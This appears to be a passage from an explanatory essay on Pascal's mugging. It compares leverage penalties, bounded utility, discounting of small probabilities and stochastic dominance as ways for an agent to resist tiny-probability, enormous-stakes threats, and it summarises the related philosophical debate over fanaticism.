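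The simple version of the penalty limits p+ and p− to at most 10^-100. If each victim counts as one unit of harm, each hypothesis contributes at most about 1 unit, and the residual can't be larger than that. This limit stays the same when the stranger names a bigger number, because the probability falls as fast as the stakes rise. Yudkowsky, who still rejected cancellation, saw no other way to stop the threat from dominating.

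A limit of about 1 unit is not quite low enough. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that assigns a probability of exactly 1/3^^^3 to a stranger's promise to save 3^^^3 people for five dollars. The agent expects to save one life for that amount, which it considers a good price, and it negotiates the stranger down to a penny for a five-hundredth of the lives. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity, which he expects would also make the infinite sum of expected values converge. In the standard example, the complexity of the story accounts for the factor of 10^-40, and multiplying by 10^-100 for leverage gives a p+ of 10^-140. The residual is then 10^-42, so the agent refuses.

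The counting argument applies to people, and other commenters found threats it doesn't cover. One pointed out that the stranger could threaten to create a factory farm with 3^^^^^3 pigs. Someone deciding whether to pay already knows they are not a pig, so it is unclear why the number of pigs should make their position improbable. Another proposed a single giant mind whose death would matter as much as the deaths of 3^^^^3 humans. This threat has no crowd of victims to make the decision-maker's position unusual, although the same commenter wondered whether we should then expect to be figments inside the giant mind.

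Bostrom's mugger raises the same difficulty, since he promises all the happy days to Pascal himself. Yudkowsky's later version can count points in a causal network instead of people. Its premise is that few points can have a unique influence over vast numbers of others, which seems to cover pigs, and perhaps the many future moments of Pascal's life. It would not cover an enormous harm that involved few parts of the world.

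The universal prior doesn't include a leverage penalty either. A commenter imagined a stranger who promises to make all the victims aware that they are powerless. Anyone who hasn't been told this can then be sure that, if the story is true, they are the one with the choice. A short program can still describe the whole scenario, so the universal prior assigns it a probability far above 1/N. A designer who wants the penalty has to add it to the prior and decide what it counts.

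In his original post, Yudkowsky considered a related change, a penalty for computations that need a lot of time or memory. Simulating N people takes at least N steps, so dividing a program's probability by its running time would also limit the residual. But it would favour explanations of everything else that need little computation. He asked whether such an agent should conclude that the galaxies are "tiny lights on a painted backdrop", because computing a backdrop takes less memory than computing galaxies.

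### What the penalty does with strong evidence

*Pascal's Muggle* is named after an agent that applies the leverage penalty too rigidly. The stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). The agent gives this a probability of one in a googolplex and refuses. The stranger then tears open the sky, and people on the next street scream. The agent accepts that the stranger has extraordinary powers but still refuses to believe that he will save so many people. Overcoming odds of a googolplex to one takes more than 10^100 bits of evidence, and no human brain can receive that much. Whatever the agent experienced, a chance rearrangement of its neurons would always be a more likely explanation.

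Suppose the same agent works as a physicist, and a colleague shows it some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, so anyone alive today could affect that many lives by helping or harming humanity's survival. The rule meant to protect the agent from a stranger's story now makes it conclude that these well-supported equations must be wrong.

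Yudkowsky argues that the problem is less serious at the scale of the known universe. Suppose the future could hold 10^80 centuries of life, and its fate depends on the roughly hundred billion humans who have ever lived. The leverage penalty gives us a prior of about 10^-68 of being among those humans, which about 226 bits of evidence can overcome. Yudkowsky estimates that our eyes send us a million bits per second, so looking around the room provides enough evidence if only humans on Earth have experiences like ours.

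For stakes of 3^^^3 lives, no experience is enough to make the story credible, but evidence still affects what the agent should do. Yudkowsky supposes that the hole in the sky favours the stranger's claim by a billion to one. The probability then rises from 1/3^^^3 to 10^9/3^^^3. Multiplying by 3^^^3 lives gives an expected billion lives saved, so the agent pays. It would have valued the offer equally if the stranger had named a larger number, because only the strength of the evidence matters.

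Yudkowsky found this reasoning "overly clever". The agent hands over five dollars while remaining almost certain that the money will do nothing. He would prefer an agent that questioned its prior when it saw something the prior had made seem practically impossible. A limited agent might have miscalculated, whereas one with unlimited computing power would already know everything its prior implied and would have no need to question it. He added that the agent must actually see the evidence. Otherwise the stranger could ask it to imagine a hole in the sky, get it to admit that it would believe him if it saw one, and argue that it should therefore give his claim a higher probability now. It remained unclear how to program this response, and Yudkowsky called the whole problem "wide-open".

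One can also explain the agent's change of mind without a leverage penalty. If the agent's policy is to pay before the sky opens, anyone who can say a large number can collect. If it pays only afterwards, a person must be able to tear open the sky to collect, and someone who can do that has no need to lie for five dollars. So an agent might refuse at first and pay later even if it gave the story a probability far above 1/N all along. This seems close to how a sensible person would react. But for an agent with unbounded utility, attracting liars matters only if it changes the chance of the enormous harm.

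### Putting a limit on utility

Instead of changing its beliefs, an agent could limit how much any outcome counts. Krishnaswami, who brought McGee's Dutch book into the 2007 discussion, proposed replacing each utility f with f/(f + 1), which never reaches 1. A version for gains and losses with a limit of B is

bounded utility = B × f / (B + |f|)

Utilities much smaller than B barely change, while enormous ones approach B or −B. This changes only the agent's choices between risky options. Guaranteed outcomes keep their order, so an agent that would rather cure 1,000,001 people than cure a million and receive a dollar still has that preference.

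A limit on utility also shows when approximate cancellation is safe. Suppose the agent uses slightly wrong probabilities. Let d be the total variation distance between the right and wrong ones, meaning the largest error in the probability of any event. This is half the sum of the errors for all the separate outcomes, since any probability wrongly added to some must come from others. No outcome's utility is larger in size than B, so

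error in expected value ≤ B × (sum of the errors) = 2Bd

An agent that treats p+ and p− as equal when they differ by d therefore miscalculates the value of refusing by at most 2Bd. If this is less than c, the cost of paying, the agent would refuse even with the right probabilities, so it can safely ignore the difference. In the standard example, p+ and p− differ by at most about 10^-40, so any B below 5 × 10^39 is low enough, whichever hypothesis is more probable and however many victims the stranger names.

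A bound of 10^100 doesn't help. With the actual difference of 10^-42, the possible error is 2 × 10^58, and the formula for bounded utility gives a residual of 5 × 10^57, so the agent pays. A commenter on the original post stated the general rule that an agent whose utilities differ by a factor of X can become "a fanatic who banks on scenarios that only occur with probability 1/X". Any bound makes expected values converge, but to protect the agent from the stranger, the bound must be small compared with one divided by the probabilities involved.

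A bound of 10^39 units is high enough for ordinary concerns. If a life is worth five million dollars, or a million units, the lives of everyone alive today are worth about 10^16 units. The bound does affect how an agent values the distant future. Bostrom has estimated that civilisation originating on Earth might support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives, worth 10^58 units at the same rate. An agent with a bound of 10^39 would value that future almost the same as one with a trillionth as many lives.

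Someone could object that the last life matters as much as the first. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) distinguishes two views that bear on this objection. On the first, degrees of value are fixed before we consider risk, and we should maximise expected value. If each life has equal value, we must then be risk-neutral about saving lives. On the second, utility only represents an agent's preferences among risky options. Standard axioms for such preferences require the agent to maximise the expectation of some increasing function of the lives saved, but this function can level off even if the agent values each life equally and always prefers to save more.

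This answers the objection by allowing a great deal of caution. Tarsney points out that the same axioms don't require anyone to prefer a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 0.51 chance of saving ten. An agent with a bound has to base its attitude to such choices on something other than those axioms.

The bound also protects an agent only while the agent's utility is far from it. Suppose B is 10^39, and the agent believes that the universe already contains 10^60 units of good. Its bounded utility is already nearly 10^39, so losing five dollars lowers it by only about 10^-42. If the stranger's threat would turn the total into −10^100, the loss is about 2 × 10^39. Multiplying that by the difference in probability gives about 0.002, far more than the new value of the five dollars, so the agent pays. The test 2Bd < c is still valid, but c has shrunk so much that the inequality is no longer satisfied.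 The designer could avoid this by applying the limit to the changes an agent makes instead of to the total, but would then have to say what the changes are measured from.

In 2007, Wei Dai proposed limiting the weight of each person instead of the total. Each person would count in proportion to 2^(−L), where L is the number of bits needed to describe their universe and find them in it. The combined weight of everyone in a simulation then can't exceed the probability of the program that runs it, so adding victims doesn't make the threat grow without limit. Yudkowsky asked whether he would become more valuable if he built a huge arrow in orbit that pointed at him, since a short program could then find him. Wei Dai conceded that this was a serious problem, but noted that the arrow would make everyone near Yudkowsky more valuable by almost the same factor.

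An agent might impose such a limit on itself. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a machine whose only aim is to make paperclips. Someone claims to control the universe and threatens to eradicate paperclips everywhere unless the machine hands over a few resources. A probability as small as 10^-12 might be enough to make it comply, so the machine might change its utility function to become immune. But it would judge the change by its current utility function. If the remaining difference favours complying, the machine would expect a later refusal to be disastrous, so it should make the change only if immunity would make such threats less likely.

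### Ignoring small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 treating very small probabilities as zero, in response to the St. Petersburg game, which he had invented. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the proposal in 2019 under the name "Nicolausian discounting". An agent that follows it sets probabilities below some threshold to zero and then maximises expected utility. With a threshold of 10^-12, p+ and p− both become zero in the standard example, and the agent refuses. Nicholas Smith defended the proposal differently in 2014, arguing that no practical activity can demand infinite precision, so for any decision there is some probability below which a rational agent may ignore an outcome. His argument allows the threshold to vary between decisions and doesn't determine where it should be.

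Kaj Sotala tried to find a less arbitrary threshold in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015). He argued that we use expected value for a single gamble because someone who accepts many such gambles will probably end up with about the average result. This reason fails when a gamble is too unlikely to pay off even once. Suppose a gamble offers a 10^-21 probability of 10^100 happy lives. Someone who took it every second for 60 years would take it about 1.9 billion times, and would still have a 99.9999999998 per cent chance of never winning.

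Sotala's first rule ignores a probability if, over the agent's lifetime, the event would happen less than once on average. In his example, an agent with 1,000 units of time has three kinds of action:

| Action | Time per attempt | Chance of success | Expected successes in a lifetime | Expected utility per attempt | Lifetime value under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 333 | 2 | 2,000 |
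| B | 3 | 10^-14 | 3.3 × 10^-12 | astronomically large | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1/100 | 2 | 20 | 4,000 |

The agent chooses C. An agent that maximised expected value would have chosen B every time and almost certainly got nothing.

Sotala acknowledged that a threshold of one event per lifetime was probably too high, since by that standard people shouldn't wear seat belts, but he had no principled way to choose a lower one. One reader replied that lowering the number until it gives the right answers removes the problem by definition without solving it. Another suggested choosing the threshold that gives the best median result, where half of the agent's possible lives would go better than that result and half would go worse.

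The threshold also depends on how many decisions an agent makes. Someone who makes 1.9 billion decisions in a lifetime would ignore probabilities below about 5 × 10^-10. An artificial agent that made a trillion decisions a second would have to run for 3 × 10^20 years before it took a probability of 10^-40 seriously, so it would still ignore the stranger. But under the rule, a faster agent should worry about risks that a slower one ignores, even if the two face the same choice and agree about everything else.

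A sharp threshold can make an agent's priorities change suddenly. One reader described a person who expects to live for 80 years and a terrible event that happens once every 80.01 years on average. Under Sotala's first rule, the person should ignore the event, but if it happened every 79.99 years, preventing it might become the purpose of their life. Another reader tried phasing the probability in gradually, so that an event counts partly if the agent expects it between 0.01 and 1 times in a lifetime. For enormous stakes, this only moves the jump to about one event in 8,000 years, because even a small fraction of an enormous harm outweighs everything else. That reader concluded that something like bounded utility was needed.

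A more basic objection is that one can divide any risk into parts that are small enough to ignore. Suppose an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. If you consider each disease separately, you can ignore them all and eat what you like. But if the diseases are independent, the chance of getting at least one is about 63 per cent, and you should change your diet. The rule gives opposite answers depending on whether you group the diseases. A planner that prunes unlikely branches can make the same mistake.

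One repair is to ignore the extremes of the whole distribution instead of individual outcomes. The agent ranks everything that could happen from worst to best and ignores the worst 10^-12 of the probability and the best 10^-12. Dividing a disease into a thousand varieties doesn't make the agent ignore it, since the varieties stay together in the ranking and keep their total probability.

The agent can still evaluate its choices separately. Suppose it can save five dollars by taking a 10^-13 risk of killing everyone. The risk falls within the ignored part, so the agent takes it. If it takes a trillion such risks, it has a 9.5 per cent chance of killing everyone, though it would have refused the whole series as a single plan. To prevent this, it must evaluate its choices together, but then it has to decide which choices belong together.

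Others can also exploit the rule. A reader of Sotala's post described an "Inverse Lottery" with 10,000 tickets. Each ticket pays its holder one dollar, except for one chosen at random, whose holder must pay $20,000. Someone who ignores one-in-10,000 chances would treat a ticket as a free dollar. If everyone reasons this way, the organiser makes about $10,000.

### Requiring only what dominance requires

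Tarsney starts from a much weaker principle than expected value. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of payoff, and more likely to reach some level. For example, suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if the same coin lands tails. The first ticket is better if the coin lands heads, but the second dominates it because both have the same chance of paying at least $1 and only the second can pay $2. Almost every theory of rational choice rules out dominated options. Tarsney proposes that an option is permissible if and only if no other option dominates it.

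By itself this rule permits too much. It doesn't require anyone to choose a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000 lives over a 0.51 chance of saving ten, since the second option has the better chance of saving at least one. Tarsney's main result is that uncertainty about the rest of the world makes the rule more demanding. An agent that cares about the total value in the world doesn't know how much there is apart from the result of its own choice. This amount, the background, is independent of what the agent does, and the total is the background plus the result of the choice. Even if neither of two options dominates the other on its own, one can dominate once the background is added to both.

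In the standard example, the agent's uncertainty about the background follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that fall off exponentially on both sides. A scale s sets its width, and half of the probability lies within about 0.7s of the centre. Paying dominates only if, for every possible total, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that total as refusing does.

Take any total above the centre. Paying lowers the result by c, which reduces the chance of reaching that total by a fraction of about c/s. Refusing reduces the same chance by a fraction of about p+ − p−, because the harm is large enough to ruin almost any world. Paying is therefore at least as good for these totals when

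p+ − p− ≥ c/s, or s ≥ c/(p+ − p−)

Below the centre, the five dollars matter less in proportion, so a scale that satisfies this condition is large enough there too. With a difference of 10^-42, paying dominates only if s is at least about 10^42 units. If s is smaller, paying gives a worse chance of reaching some totals and refusing a worse chance of reaching others, so neither dominates and the agent may do either. The condition doesn't depend on N, so once the threatened harm is much larger than s, the stranger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

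Paying to avoid an ordinary risk becomes obligatory with far less background uncertainty. If paying 1 unit removes a one-in-1,000 chance of losing a million, a scale of about 1,000 units is enough. Tarsney's two general theorems support this contrast with Pascalian choices. If the background has large enough tails, the option with the higher expected value comes to dominate as the background becomes more uncertain, but this takes much more uncertainty when the advantage depends on a tiny probability of an extreme result. With a normal distribution, whose tails fall off faster, the advantage of keeping the five dollars grows at high totals, and paying never quite dominates.

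If p+ and p− are equal, refusing dominates for any background, because paying is the same gamble with c subtracted. Refusing also dominates if paying is more likely to bring the harm. So the rule leaves both options open only when the difference favours paying and the background uncertainty is too small to make that difference decisive. Tarsney considers this the right result for long shots. He thinks most of us don't find it irrational to take a tiny chance of doing astronomical good, but don't think anyone is required to.

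The rule protects an agent only if its background uncertainty is limited. At a million units per life, a scale of 10^42 corresponds to 10^36 lives. An agent that is seriously unsure whether the future will contain almost nobody or Bostrom's 10^52 people has far wider uncertainty than that, and if its distribution is Laplace, it would have to pay. Its obligations in the alley then depend on its uncertainty about people it can't affect. Tarsney admits that this seems implausible at first and tries to defend it. He also assumes that the agent has precise probabilities. If the agent has only a range of values for p+ − p−, some positive and some negative, neither option dominates under every probability function the agent allows.

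### Why no rule keeps everything

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2023) that the difficulty isn't specific to expected value. Suppose you hold a ticket that is certain to give you a benefit of 1 unit. Someone offers to exchange it for a ticket whose prize is 1,000 times as large and whose chance of winning is 99 per cent as large. They keep offering exchanges on the same terms, and each one looks very attractive. After 9,165 exchanges, the probability of winning anything is below 10^-40.

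If you should accept every exchange, and preferences are transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the last ticket is better than the first. This leads to fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny probability of a sufficiently large good. You can avoid this conclusion only by refusing some exchange or giving up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas call the first response timid, since it means refusing a slightly smaller chance of a better prize, no matter how much better it is.

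Under the rules discussed above, agents stop exchanging tickets at different points. An agent with a utility bound of 10^39 accepts 14 exchanges, which leave it with an 87 per cent chance of a prize of 10^42. The utility of that prize is within a thousandth of the limit, so no larger prize is worth another one per cent reduction in the agent's chances. An agent that ignores probabilities below 10^-12 accepts 2,749 exchanges and refuses the next. An agent without transitive preferences might accept them all and still prefer the first ticket to the last, but someone could then charge it a small fee to return to the first ticket and start again.

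A leverage penalty doesn't answer the paradox, because it changes how likely the agent thinks such prizes are, not how it should choose if it knew the odds. An agent convinced that a ticket really offered those odds would still accept every exchange. The penalty's defenders can reply that no agent will ever be in this position, but that reply depends on how well the prior handles the cases of the pigs and the hole in the sky.

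Wilkinson defended fanaticism in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). One of his arguments uses the same effect of background uncertainty as Tarsney's rule. Suppose an agent rejects fanaticism, cares about the total value in history, and never chooses a dominated option. It might choose a safe good over a long shot if it knew exactly how much value there had been in ancient Egypt, but if it were uncertain enough about that value, the long shot would dominate and it would have to choose the long shot. The agent would therefore need to study Egyptology to decide what to do today, although nothing it does can affect the ancient Egyptians.

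A second argument is that the agent may choose against a preference it knows it would have after learning more, which seems strange. For example, it may know that it will prefer the safe good whatever historians discover about ancient India, but prefer the long shot until they report because it is uncertain what they will find.

Russell replied in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2023) that the general principles behind such arguments also conflict with fanaticism. The St. Petersburg game shows this conflict for the second argument. Suppose an agent with unbounded utility can choose between the winnings from two separate but identical games. Whatever the first game pays will be finite, so after learning the result the agent would prefer the second game, which has an infinite expected value. If the agent should follow the preference it knows it would have after learning the result, it should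 choose the second game now. But the same reasoning favours the first game over the second. Russell concluded that restricting the principles to simpler cases could rescue the arguments, but that this leaves the question unresolved.

In *Against Anti-fanaticism* (2024), Tarsney argued that no one can consistently prefer the sure good in all such cases, given three plausible principles. The principles are that preferences must not go in a circle, that an option that is clearly better in the relevant sense must not lose to a worse one, and that any outcome could be made better or worse. He recommended incomplete preferences as a middle position between fanaticism and always preferring the sure good, so that in some cases an agent prefers neither the sure good nor the long shot. An agent with a range of probabilities may also lack a preference, but here the agent may lack one even when it knows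 the probabilities exactly.

Some people would act on the remaining difference. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post wrote that paying would make "perfect sense" to a true altruist. Another argued that we should go along with an AI's answer if we trusted its calculations, had no reason to think it biased, and knew it had considered the effects of being open to such threats. This commenter wrote, "if the probabilities come out asymmetric, so be it," and said that too many lives were at stake to get the answer wrong.

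This position is consistent and its conditions are reasonable, but they are hard to meet. The calculation has to include every hypothesis with stakes large enough to matter, and under the universal prior the sum doesn't converge. If the agent limits its hypotheses to make the sum finite, the answer depends on which limits it chooses. Someone who accepts fanaticism in principle can therefore still doubt that any particular agent has found an asymmetry it ought to follow.

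The table compares the rules in the standard example, in which p+ exceeds p− by 10^-42. The third column assumes the agent starts far from its utility bound.

| Rule | What it changes | Result in the standard example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value with unbounded utility | Nothing | Pay, residual 10^58 | Fanaticism, and sums that may not converge |
| Leverage and complexity penalties | p+ and p− | Refuse, residual 10^-42 | May reject overwhelming evidence, and depends on who or what counts |
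| Utility bound of 10^39 | The stakes | Refuse, residual 0.001 | Near the bound, refuses slightly riskier but vastly better prizes |
| Utility bound of 10^100 | The stakes | Pay, residual 5 × 10^57 | The bound is too high to help |
| Ignoring probabilities below 10^-12 | p+ and p− | Refuse, residual 0 | Depends on how one divides up outcomes or choices |
| Stochastic dominance, Laplace scale below 10^42 | The rule of choice | Either | Gives no verdict here |
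| Stochastic dominance, Laplace scale above 10^42 | The rule of choice | Pay | Depends on uncertainty about things the agent can't affect |
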